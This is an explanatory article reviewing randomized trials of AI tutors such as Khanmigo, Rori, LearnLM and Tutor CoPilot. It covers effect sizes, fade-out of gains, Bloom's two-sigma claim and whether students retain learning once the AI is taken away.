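# How far early randomized trials of AI tutoring predict lasting educational impact

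## What do trials of AI tutors measure, and what would a lasting effect be?

An AI tutor is a system built on a large language model and designed to teach through dialogue, hints or guided practice. It differs from a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, which students use without any added teaching design. Khanmigo, which the education nonprofit Khan Academy launched in 2023, is a typical AI tutor. It appears beside a practice exercise and gives the student questions and hints instead of the answer. Researchers have since run randomized trials of such systems in schools and universities. The results range from very large gains to none, with a few cases of harm, and most trials tested students within hours or weeks. Schools and governments that pay for AI tutors usually hope that whole populations of students will know more years later.

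### Random assignment and the comparison condition

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the tutor. Without random assignment, comparing users with non-users partly means comparing keen students with less keen ones. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), which reports an experiment with Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, points out that the strongest results for learning platforms often come from a small, self-selected minority of heavy users, who might well have done better anyway. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in motivation, prior knowledge and traits nobody measured. If their scores later differ by more than chance would produce, the tutor is the likely cause.

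Researchers often randomize classes, grades or schools instead of individual students, because a teacher can't easily teach two different lessons at once. Oreopoulos and Low randomized whole grades within each school, 53 grades in all. The precision of such a trial depends heavily on the number of groups randomized, so a trial with thousands of students in a few schools can still produce an imprecise estimate.

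The comparison condition is what the students without the AI tutor did instead. In Tennessee they continued their usual remedial mathematics, a mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other practice software that had no conversational AI. The trial therefore measured the gain over a fairly active alternative, and the same software would probably have shown a larger gain over no extra help. The treated grades received Khan Academy's exercises and Khanmigo together, so the comparison cannot separate the tutor's effect from that of the exercises.

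### From test points to effect sizes

Tests use different scales, so researchers convert score differences into an effect size, which is the difference in average outcome between the treated and comparison groups divided by the standard deviation (SD) of scores. The SD measures how widely scores spread around the average. If the comparison group averages 60 points, the tutored group averages 66, and the SD is 15, the effect size is (66 − 60) / 15 = 0.40 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. An effect of 0.10 SD would move the same student to the 54th percentile, and an effect of 2 SD to the 98th.

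The result depends on which students' SD is used as the divisor. If a trial admits only struggling students, whose scores vary less and have an SD of 10, the same six points become 0.60 SD. In a real example from Matthew Kraft of Brown University, a Chicago tutoring programme had an effect of 0.23 SD using the comparison group's SD and 0.19 SD using the national SD.

### Being offered a tutor and using one

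Some students never open the tool they are given, and take-up measures how many use it and how much. Suppose a district offers an AI tutor to 1,000 students, of whom 400 use it and gain 0.25 SD, while the other 600 gain nothing. The average gain across all 1,000 is 0.10 SD, which is the intention-to-treat effect, or the average effect of being assigned the tutor. Dividing it by the share who took part (0.10 / 0.40) gives the effect on participants, 0.25 SD. This calculation is valid only if the offer had no effect on students who didn't use the tutor and no one in the comparison group got access to it. Even then, the estimate applies to students who chose to take part, and students who need persuading may gain less.

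Oreopoulos and Low found that assignment to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year. The implied effect of a full year of active participation in that second year was 0.14 SD. The effect of assignment, called the intention-to-treat effect, is smaller because it still counts students who left the remedial sessions as their scores improved. A district deciding whether to buy the software should look first at the intention-to-treat effect, because the district will also pay for students who drop out or never start.

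### How large is a large effect?

Many readers still judge effect sizes by thresholds that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s. In 2020, Kraft proposed new thresholds to replace them in education trials that use standardized achievement tests.

| Label | Cohen | Kraft |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 SD | under 0.05 SD |
| Medium | 0.5 SD | 0.05 to under 0.20 SD |
| Large | 0.8 SD | 0.20 SD or more |

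Cohen's thresholds rest on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments in social psychology, mostly with undergraduates, and Cohen recommended them only where no better basis existed. Kraft had a better basis in 1,942 effect sizes from 747 randomized trials in education. Their median was 0.10 SD, and about a quarter were zero or negative. By fifth grade, students improve by about 0.40 SD or less over a school year, so a programme that adds 0.20 SD has added at least half a year's normal progress. The Tennessee result falls below Cohen's threshold for a small effect but is a medium effect by Kraft's, and the programme is cheap at roughly $15 per student per year.

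Kraft's scale applies to standardized tests, so it is no basis for calling a gain of 0.7 SD on an end-of-lesson quiz "large". Press coverage often translates effects into "months of learning", which can mislead because young children progress much faster than teenagers. An effect of 0.20 SD in mathematics is less than two months of progress for a second grader but more than seven for a ninth grader.

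### The ladder of outcomes

What a trial can say about lasting impact depends mostly on which outcome the researchers measured. The possible outcomes form a rough ladder, from the easiest to move to the hardest. Take a tutor that teaches fractions:

| Outcome | What researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| Assisted performance | Practice problems solved with the tutor open |
| Unassisted test straight afterwards | Fractions problems at the end of the lesson or unit, without AI |
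| Delayed test | Similar problems, without AI, weeks or months later |
| Transfer | Ratios or algebra, which the tutor never covered |
| End-of-year standardized test | The state mathematics exam, where fractions are one topic among many |
| Attainment and earnings | Courses passed, qualifications, adult income |

An AI tutor's effect can shrink on later outcomes, either because more time has passed or because those outcomes are less closely related to what the tutor taught.

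A gain can also disappear as soon as students work without the AI, because the AI can do their thinking for them. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

The effect of even good tutoring fades with time. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Guru, a biology tutor that held typed conversations with students years before large language models. Sessions with Guru raised scores by 0.71 SD on an immediate test and by 0.36 SD on a test one to two weeks later. Human tutors raised them by 0.66 and 0.39 SD. The trial had only 34 students, all volunteers from one school, and the tutoring was in addition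 to normal lessons, so the exact effect sizes deserve little weight. Still, the effect fell by a similar amount with human tutors and with Guru, so the decline is hard to attribute to the software.

The drop in effect from a narrow test to a broad one is often larger. Olney and colleagues describe a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of earlier tutoring software, in which the typical effect was 0.73 SD on tests that researchers wrote themselves and 0.13 SD on standardized tests. The type of test predicted the size of the effect better than any other feature of the studies. The gap exists partly because a tutor that covers one topic cannot do much for a score that covers twenty, and probably also because researchers write questions close to what their software teaches.

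Higher test scores may or may not improve students' later lives. Kraft gives the example of a group of high-performing Boston charter high schools that admit students by lottery. They had large effects on test scores, more moderate effects on college entry and limited effects on college completion. But according to *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025), some early programmes apparently improved adult outcomes even though their effects on measured cognitive skills had faded. So the ladder is not a strict sequence, and a test score is an imperfect surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a later one that researchers cannot yet observe.

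### Persistence, fade-out and failed transfer

Watts and colleagues define the persistence rate as the effect at follow-up divided by the effect at the end of the programme, for the same skill. If a programme raises mathematics scores by 0.30 SD at the end and the difference is 0.10 SD a year later, the persistence rate is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33 percent, and the other 67 percent is fade-out.

Fade-out can happen even if nobody forgets anything. In the earlier example, the tutored group averaged 66 points and the comparison group 60. If a year later they average 75 and 73 on the same scale, both groups have learned, but the comparison group has learned more in the meantime. The effect has dropped from 0.40 SD to 0.13 SD, which is again a persistence rate of 33 percent.

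The words "for the same skill" distinguish fade-out from failed transfer. If the fractions tutor raises fractions scores by 0.30 SD but does not change algebra scores, the gain has failed to transfer, however long the fractions gain lasts. Fade-out happens when the tutored students' fractions scores slip back towards the comparison group's over the next year. If a trial uses its own fractions quiz in June and the state exam the following spring, a smaller effect on the second test could come from either.

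The rate is also unreliable when the first effect is small. If the effect is 0.06 SD at the end of a programme, ordinary sampling error at either test can give the ratio almost any value, so it is better to read the ratio alongside the two effects used to calculate it.

An AI tutor would have a lasting effect if the randomly assigned groups still scored differently, on tests taken without AI, a year or more after the tutoring stopped. Watts and colleagues examined 87 randomized trials with follow-ups and found that the effects of most programmes faded. Many people expect the opposite, on the theory that "skills beget skills": a student who understands fractions finds algebra easier, so the early lead grows. If a school keeps its AI tutor running every year, its students' gains might build up or level off, and we can't tell which from how much of the gain persisted after a programme that stopped.

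### Bloom's two sigma and the predictions of 2023

Much of the early hope for AI tutors goes back to a 1984 claim by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, that one-to-one tutoring could raise achievement by two SDs (two "sigmas", after the Greek letter for the SD). Bloom called this a problem because no school system could afford a tutor for every student.

The evidence was two doctoral dissertations, by Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel of the University of Texas reread both for *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024) and judged the experiments small but well designed. Anania and Burke randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to whole-class teaching, to tutoring, or to "mastery learning", which adds quizzes and corrective feedback to class teaching. After three weeks, the tutored students outscored the whole-class group by about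 two standard deviations. But the test covered only what they had just studied, probability or map-making, topics the researchers had picked because they were new to the students. The tutored students also got the extra quizzes and feedback and, by Burke's account, about an hour more instruction a week.

Olney and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of tutoring. Averaged over the two dissertations, tutoring combined with mastery learning produced an effect of 1.91 SD, and mastery learning alone produced 1.06 SD. If the two effects add up, tutoring itself accounts for about 0.85 SD. This is still an effect on a narrow test taken straight after the teaching.

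Later reviews found much smaller effects. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) pooled 96 randomized studies of human tutoring and estimated an effect of 0.37 SD. The published version, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (2024), lowered the estimate to 0.29 SD. According to von Hippel, none of the 96 studies produced a two-sigma effect.

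Bloom's figure still framed the debate when AI tutors arrived. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, introduced Khanmigo in a 2023 TED talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, and showed Bloom's bell curves. Bloom had drawn these by hand as an illustration and had not fitted them to data. Khan foresaw giving "every student on the planet an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor" and spoke of turning the two-sigma problem into a "2 sigma opportunity". The same spring, GeekWire reported Bill Gates's prediction that AI would eventually "be as good a tutor as any human ever could". Gates was more guarded about timing and warned investors to expect many dead ends.

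Khan named no test or date in the talk, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as success. Three years later, Khan told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for many students because they hardly used it (*Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*). Some readers concluded that AI tutoring had failed. Khan objected in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, writing that the first version had changed learning less than many had hoped, and that Khan Academy had since built the tutor into the practice problems so that students no longer had to seek it out.

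## What did the first trials of AI tutors find?

Much of the optimism about AI tutors rests on five randomized trials conducted between 2023 and 2025 at Harvard and in Ghana, Nigeria, Britain and the southern United States. All five reported gains. A Brookings Institution commentary, *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026), cites four of them as showing "substantial learning gains across all studies". The sizes of the gains are hard to compare because the students without AI did very different things. At Harvard they sat in a well-taught class, while in Ghana and Nigeria they got no extra sessions. In the British and American trials, the most interesting comparison is with human tutors.

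### An AI lesson instead of a class

In the fall of 2023 Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared AI-taught physics lessons with ordinary class meetings in a Harvard course for life-science students. Kestin taught the course and had built the tutor, PS2 Pal, on OpenAI's GPT models. The team supplied it with the correct solutions and instructed it to keep its replies short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. The 194 students formed two groups and studied two topics, surface tension and fluid flow, in consecutive weeks. In the first week one group worked with PS2 Pal at home while the other went to class, and in the second week they swapped.

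Students took a short test before and after each lesson. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports average final scores of 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. It also reports that learning gains, meaning the improvement over the first test, were about double with the tutor. If both groups started at about the same level, these numbers imply a starting score of roughly 2.8, so students gained about 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class.

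The trial compared the AI tutor with a demanding alternative, class meetings in a course that Harvard had refined over many years, where students worked through problems together while an instructor gave feedback. The trial is therefore good evidence that a carefully prepared AI lesson can introduce a topic at least as well as a good class meeting. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI, since the students at home also worked alone and at their own pace. It also didn't test whether students would choose to use the tutor, because the researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*.

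The swap after one week also limits what the trial could show about later effects. By the end, every student had taken one lesson of each kind, so final grades or later course choices could not show an effect of AI tutoring. A delayed test on surface tension could still have compared students who studied that topic with the AI and students who studied it in class. Kestin told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report that the tutor's best use was to introduce material before class. As a homework assistant, it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones.

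### Extra sessions instead of none

The trial in Ghana lasted much longer. It tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that students use through WhatsApp. Rori's maker, Rising Academies, also runs the schools where the trial took place. Rori has a curriculum of more than 500 short lessons, and it responds to a wrong answer with a hint and then a worked solution. It uses language models so that students can type in ordinary language. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, randomly assigned five schools to use Rori for two half-hour sessions a week and six schools to continue without it. Students took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023.

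| | February score | August score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools with Rori | 20.29 | 25.42 | 5.13 |
| Schools without Rori | 20.20 | 22.32 | 2.12 |

Students who used the AI tutor gained 3.01 points more than the comparison students. The standard deviation was a little over 8 points, so the effect size was 0.36 standard deviations. Henkel and colleagues describe this as roughly an extra year of learning, partly because the comparison students gained only about two points in the same period.

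The figure is less certain than the paper's p-value (below 0.001) suggests, for two reasons. First, the calculation treats the 477 students as if each had been randomly assigned, but the trial randomly assigned 11 schools. If one or two of the Rori schools had a good year for other reasons, the average would rise noticeably. Second, the results leave out many students. Of those who took the first test, about 30 percent in the Rori schools and 20 percent in the others missed the final one, mostly because of irregular attendance. Henkel and colleagues argue that this does not bias the result because they measured each remaining student's improvement. That would be right if absent students improve as fast as the rest, but students who often miss school probably improve more slowly, and the Rori schools lost more of them.

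Students used Rori during study hall, in addition to the mathematics lessons that everyone had. The trial therefore estimates the effect of an extra hour a week of guided practice with Rori. Part of the 0.36 SD gain may come from the extra mathematics, which a worksheet could also have supplied, so the result does not establish whether AI teaches better than other methods. This hardly matters for a school with spare phones and an empty study period, because the alternative is no extra practice and Rori costs only about $5 per student per year.

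The Nigerian trial has the same limitation on a larger scale. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school English programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. Students used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot then running on GPT-4. The team made it more like an AI tutor by writing prompts for each lesson that told it to guide students instead of giving them answers. Students of about 15 worked in pairs at a shared computer for up to twelve 90-minute sessions, while teachers walked round and kept them on task. The comparison students attended only their normal classes.

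On a pencil-and-paper test at the end of the six weeks, students offered a place by the lottery scored 0.31 SD higher. Most summaries quote this figure, but the test covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English. The largest effect was on knowledge of AI, which the programme's first session had introduced, and the effect on English alone was 0.24 SD. The effect of 0.21 SD on the schools' own English exam is more impressive, because the schools set the exam independently and it covered far more than the twelve sessions. De Simone and colleagues compare this with a median effect of 0.10 SD across education trials in low- and middle-income countries.

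Only 64 percent of students with a place and 50 percent of the comparison group took the final test. To check how much the missing students could bias the result, De Simone and colleagues dropped the highest or lowest scorers from the group with more test-takers, and the effect stayed positive. However, the overall effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD without Idia College, a large school that supplied a third of the sample.

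De Simone and colleagues also project the effect of a full school year of the programme. They estimate a gain of 0.031 SD for each day attended, and two sessions a week for 36 weeks makes 72 days, so perfect attendance would yield 72 × 0.031 = 2.23 SD, which would match Bloom's two sigma. Even with 50 percent attendance, they expect 1.2 SD. These projections assume that the fiftieth session teaches as much as the fifth, but the evidence for a linear relationship comes from students who attended between zero and twelve sessions. Attendance was also not randomized, and better students came more often. The 0.21 to 0.31 SD that the trial measured is therefore much more reliable than the projections for a full year.

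### AI help compared with human help

The other two trials put the AI alongside human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. The schools already used Eedi, a mathematics platform. LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training in teaching. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. Ninety-one students always got a prewritten hint about their mistake. The other 74 got a live chat, and the platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

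| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because students answered that question after the chat had ended, and it covered a new topic that built on the old one. Students did clearly better after a LearnLM chat than after a hint. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is much less certain. The plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, with a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was ahead. Supervised LearnLM probably did no worse than the human tutors, but it is too early to conclude that it did better.

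The tutors approved 76.4 percent of the drafts after changing at most two characters, and a later check of all 3,617 drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Students only used LearnLM under a tutor's supervision, though Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* infers from the results that AI can be a reliable instructional tool on its own. Tutors most often stepped in to fix the pacing, because LearnLM would keep asking questions after a student had lost patience. These edits may be part of why the chats worked, and more students might have given up on an unsupervised version. The trial also could not measure cumulative learning over the seven weeks, since the same student might get a human tutor on one question and LearnLM on the next.

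Tutor CoPilot assists human tutors. When a tutor clicks a button during an online mathematics session, GPT-4 reads the recent chat and suggests replies, such as a hint or a question that gets the student to explain. Students never interact with it, so it is not an AI tutor by the definition used here. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2024) tested it from March to May 2024 with the company FEV Tutor and a large school district in the southern United States. They randomly assigned tutors rather than students, and analysed sessions between 783 tutors and 1,013 children in grades 3 to 6.

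The children had to pass a short quiz, or exit ticket, to move on to the next lesson. They passed in 62 percent of sessions with tutors who didn't have the tool and 66 percent of sessions with tutors who did. That four-point gain is the intention-to-treat effect. Wang and colleagues estimate that actually using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 points, which implies that tutors used it in fewer than a third of their sessions. The intention-to-treat gain was largest, at nine points, for the tutors whom the company had rated lowest, which makes sense if the tool mostly suggests what a skilled tutor would have thought of anyway.

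A gain of four percentage points on a pass-or-fail quiz is about 0.08 SD, since the SD of such an outcome is 0.49 at a 62 percent pass rate. By the same calculation, LearnLM's advantage was about 0.11 SD over human tutors and about 0.20 SD over hints. Single questions and short quizzes are noisy measures, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the effects in Ghana and Nigeria. Even where the trial found an advantage over human tutors, it was small.

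Wang and colleagues had planned to judge the tool by a standardized mathematics test at the end of the school year, but they found no significant improvement on it. The test was a weak one because students met whichever tutor was free, and most had only a few sessions with a tutor who had the tool. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of a full year of use. If each of thirty sessions raised the chance of passing an exit ticket by 4 percentage points, a student would pass 30 × 0.04 = 1.2 more exit tickets. In the previous year's data, each extra exit ticket passed was associated with a test score 0.02 SD higher, so the estimated gain is 1.2 × 0.02 = 0.024 SD. Even this may be too high, because motivated students probably both pass more exit tickets and do better on tests. At about $20 per tutor per year the tool might still be worth buying, but 0.024 SD is a small effect on any scale,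 including Kraft's.

### Who wrote the tests, and who was in the room?

| Trial | Who wrote the test | When students took it | Who ran the trial | Adult supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, PS2 Pal | Harvard's account names no author | Straight after each lesson | The course's teachers, who built the tutor | Staff watched the home sessions over Zoom |
| Ghana, Rori | The paper names no author | At the end of the trial, nearly seven months after the first test | Researchers from Oxford, Rising Academies (Rori's maker) and J-PAL, a research centre | A teacher in the room for technical problems |
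| Nigeria, Copilot | Experts, from the national curriculum; the schools set a second exam | At the end of the six weeks; at the end of the school term | World Bank staff | Teachers guided every session |
| Britain, LearnLM | The questions belong to the Eedi platform | Straight after the chat and at the start of the next unit | Google and Eedi, which made the model and the platform | A tutor checked every message |
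| United States, Tutor CoPilot | The quizzes belong to the tutoring lessons; the testing organisation NWEA provides the year-end test | At the end of each session; at the end of the school year | Stanford researchers, one of whom worked part-time with FEV Tutor | A human tutor taught every session |

In four of the five trials, people who had built the tool helped to evaluate it. In the fifth, the World Bank team had no stake in Copilot but had designed the programme around it. Developers often run the first trial of a new product because nobody else has access to it or much reason to pay for a trial. This doesn't make their results wrong, but schools that buy the product later may not know how to use it as well as its developers do.

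In every trial, adults were present in some form and somebody had set aside an hour for the work. The trials therefore provide little evidence about students using an AI tutor alone at home, which is how many people imagine it. The timing of the tests matters even more for judging lasting impact. The outcomes furthest from the tutoring were the Nigerian school exam and the American year-end test, both given in the same school year as the tutoring. None of the five reports describes a test taken months after the tutoring had stopped.

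### How typical are these trials?

Researchers at Stanford have twice reviewed the wider evidence. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched 818 papers for strong evidence of cause and effect and found only 20 that qualified. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues added 32 more. Of the total of 52, 42 are about tools for students. Half of the student studies in the first review took place in universities, and most of those in the update did too. The first review found no student study from an American school, while the update found five.

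Many of these experiments were very short. One lasted five minutes, another twenty, and several consisted of a single session. The Harvard trial fits this pattern, since it taught university students and tested them straight after each lesson. The other four trials are unusual in that they ran for weeks or months with schoolchildren, which makes them better evidence about schooling than most of the other experiments.

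The five famous trials are also unusually positive. Walker and colleagues describe mixed results for AI meant to help students learn. Some tools produced immediate gains, and others did no better than static materials or ordinary practice software. In one experiment on cell division, students who could search a textbook did as well as those who discussed it with an AI that used text and images. The first review also includes the Turkish experiment in which Bastani and colleagues found harm. On this wider record, there is a substantial chance that the next AI tutor will produce no measurable gain, though a reader who knew only the five famous trials would expect it to work.

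The Stanford tables include the LearnLM and Tutor CoPilot trials but not the ones from Harvard, Ghana and Nigeria. These omissions may not reflect the trials' quality, because the reviewers draw mainly on one preprint server and warn that they may miss papers that appeared elsewhere. Walker and colleagues found two American studies in which gains were still present three days to a week later. They conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether AI tools can produce long-term learning gains.

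### What has happened since

San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the Nigerian study's analysis for the World Bank and reproduced every exhibit in the paper. This rules out ordinary coding mistakes, but the rerun used the same students' test scores, so it can't show whether the programme would work again.

Google, which has built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models, reported a trial in 2026 that was larger than the British one. It ran the trial with the education organisation Fab AI and 1,423 students in Sierra Leone. According to Walker and colleagues, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and scores rose by 0.258 SD compared with standard teaching. This trial does not replicate the British one, because the country, software and comparison condition all differ. It improves on the trials in Ghana and Nigeria in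 one respect, because the AI was used within existing lessons, which makes extra teaching time a less likely explanation for the gain. As in Nigeria, students who were already ahead gained more.

At Harvard, Kestin planned to test PS2 Pal over a whole semester, and other large courses began trying similar tutors in the fall of 2024. Henkel and colleagues presented their results as the first year of a continuing programme. None of the 52 papers in the Stanford reviews reports a later test of students from any of the five trials.

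## What do students retain when the AI is taken away?

The best-known evidence comes from the Turkish high-school experiment that found harm from unrestricted AI use. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students different kinds of AI help with mathematics and then tested them without it.

### Better practice and worse exams

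In the fall of 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

The classes differed only in the practice period. Some students had just their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which was built on the same model. For GPT Tutor, teachers wrote out the solution to each problem, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. The researchers instructed the model to give hints and withhold the answer.

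| | Practice score, out of 100 | Exam score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base in practice | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor in practice | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than students who never had AI. Average exam scores were low, so this gap was about 5 points out of 100, or 0.19 SD. Students who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well as the comparison group. GPT Tutor's hints and teachers' material removed the harm, but the gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

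GPT Base could have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods or by letting them copy answers without thinking. To find out which, the researchers asked it each practice problem ten times. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that it was right only 51 percent of the time. If wrong answers had caused the harm, students should have lost most on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, which made up most of its mistakes. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that students had mainly used GPT Base as a crutch. That explanation matters more today because current models rarely get high-school mathematics wrong, so students who copy from them are more likely to get the right answer.

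GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so the trial can't show which change removed the harm. Withholding answers doesn't always help. Walker and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students, who learned more from a chatbot that gave the answer and an explanation at once than from one that began with encouragement and hints.

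### Why practice scores mislead

A practice score earned with an AI measures what the student and the AI can do together, so it can rise a lot without the student learning more. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an example from the Technical University of Munich, where Bassner and colleagues randomly assigned 452 students in an introductory programming course to do a 90-minute Java exercise with an AI tutor called Iris, with ChatGPT, or with no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise. On a supervised test without AI, the Iris group had gained 0.07 SD less than the no-AI group and the ChatGPT group 0.01 SD less, differences too small to distinguish from zero. The analysis includes only 275 of the 452 students, so it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

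Even without the AI, a test given right after a lesson may not show how much students retain. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, cite an old distinction in learning research between performance just after instruction and retention. Right after a lesson, a student can answer from fresh memory of a worked example, and some of that memory will be gone in a few days. The Turkish exam came minutes after the practice, so strictly speaking it also measured performance rather than retention.

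Conditions that improve practice scores can hurt retention. People remember an answer longer if they try to recall it than if they reread it, and they retain more from practice spread over several days than from the same practice in one sitting. They also remember more if they attempt an answer before looking it up. All of these make practice slower and more prone to error. An AI that makes practice smooth may do so by removing the effort that would have fixed the material in memory. A test during or just after practice could then make the worse of two teaching methods look better.

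Students' impressions are not a reliable guide to how much they learned either. In Turkey, the GPT Base group did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. The GPT Tutor group wrongly believed that they had done significantly better than they would have without the tutor.

### A gain that was still there after a week

Contractor and Reyes got a more encouraging result from their own experiment. In the spring of 2025 they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. One group could use ChatGPT or any other AI, and about two-thirds did. The other group could use the web and the college library but no AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without any resources. About a week later, 205 of the students came back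 and, without advance warning, took a ten-question test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

The group with access to AI scored higher both times. How much of the gain survived depends on the scale:

| Scale | Gain at once | Gain a week later | Persistence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.28 | 0.21 | 75% |
| Percentage points | 7.2 | 3.9 | 54% |

Both rows describe the same students and answers. Their results differ because effect sizes are divided by the standard deviation (SD) of scores, which changed between the tests. These figures imply an SD of about 25 points on the first test and 18 on the second. Much of that change probably comes from the number of questions. If every student knew equally much and had a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would produce an SD of about 22 points on a five-question test and 16 on a ten-question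 test. The short first test therefore made the early gain look smaller in SDs than it would have looked on a longer test. Dividing both gains by the same SD would give a persistence rate of 54 percent, whichever of the two is used.

The 54 percent figure is therefore the better estimate of how much extra knowledge remained, though it assumes that the two sets of questions were equally sensitive to what the students had learned. Using 75 percent instead would make the forecast of the gain remaining after the week about 40 percent larger.

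Neither figure is precise. The gain at one week falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 8 points. The data are compatible with students losing anywhere from none to all of the gain.

The first gain may also have been a little too high, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules by looking things up during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating accounts for 17 to 22 percent of the gain. Nobody broke the rules at the second session. Without the cheating, the first gain would have been about 5.6 to 6.0 points, and the persistence rate would rise to between 65 and 70 percent.

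Graders also rated the AI group's second essays 0.24 SD higher in overall quality. The difference was 0.34 SD for the first essays, which ChatGPT had helped some students write. The 0.24 SD estimate is about as uncertain as the one for the test, but it makes it less likely that the AI group had only memorised a few facts.

### Explaining and writing

Differences in the task may partly explain why AI access helped at Middlebury and did harm in Turkey. The Turkish students had a list of problems with definite answers, which GPT Base would supply on request. The Middlebury students had to understand a new subject, and they most often used ChatGPT to ask for explanations.

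Contractor and Reyes sorted the AI users by their chat logs. Forty-six students had used ChatGPT only to help them work, for example by explaining concepts, 7 had used it only to do the work for them, and 20 had done both. The essays of the 7 who delegated were rated 1.50 SD above the comparison group's in the first session and 0.14 SD below a week later. On the test a week later, the students who had used ChatGPT to explain concepts scored 0.24 SD above the comparison group, and those who had delegated scored 0.24 SD below it.

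This fits the Turkish result well, but the researchers randomized only access to AI. Students chose how to use it, and those who let ChatGPT write the essay may have cared less about learning the topic. They differed from the students who used it for explanations in that more of them were men (five of seven, compared with about a quarter) and they knew more about the topic at the start. Seven students are also very few, and the classification is uncertain, since a language model that sorted the same conversations put 18 students in that group.

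Better evidence comes from experiments where researchers randomly steered people towards one way of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four of them, steering learners towards explanation or their own effort raised later scores without AI by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The Turkish trial is one of the four, with a difference of 0.18 SD between GPT Tutor and GPT Base. In the Munich trial, the carefully designed tutor did no better than ChatGPT. In the sixth, by Franco and colleagues, written advice made students paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but did not improve their exam scores. So how students use AI probably affects what they learn, but telling them how to use it may not be enough.

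In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across three experiments with mathematics and reading tasks. People did better while they had the AI, then gave up more readily and did worse once they had to work alone. Those who asked it for hints later scored 0.29 SD higher on unaided problems than those who asked for answers, though here too people had chosen which to ask for.

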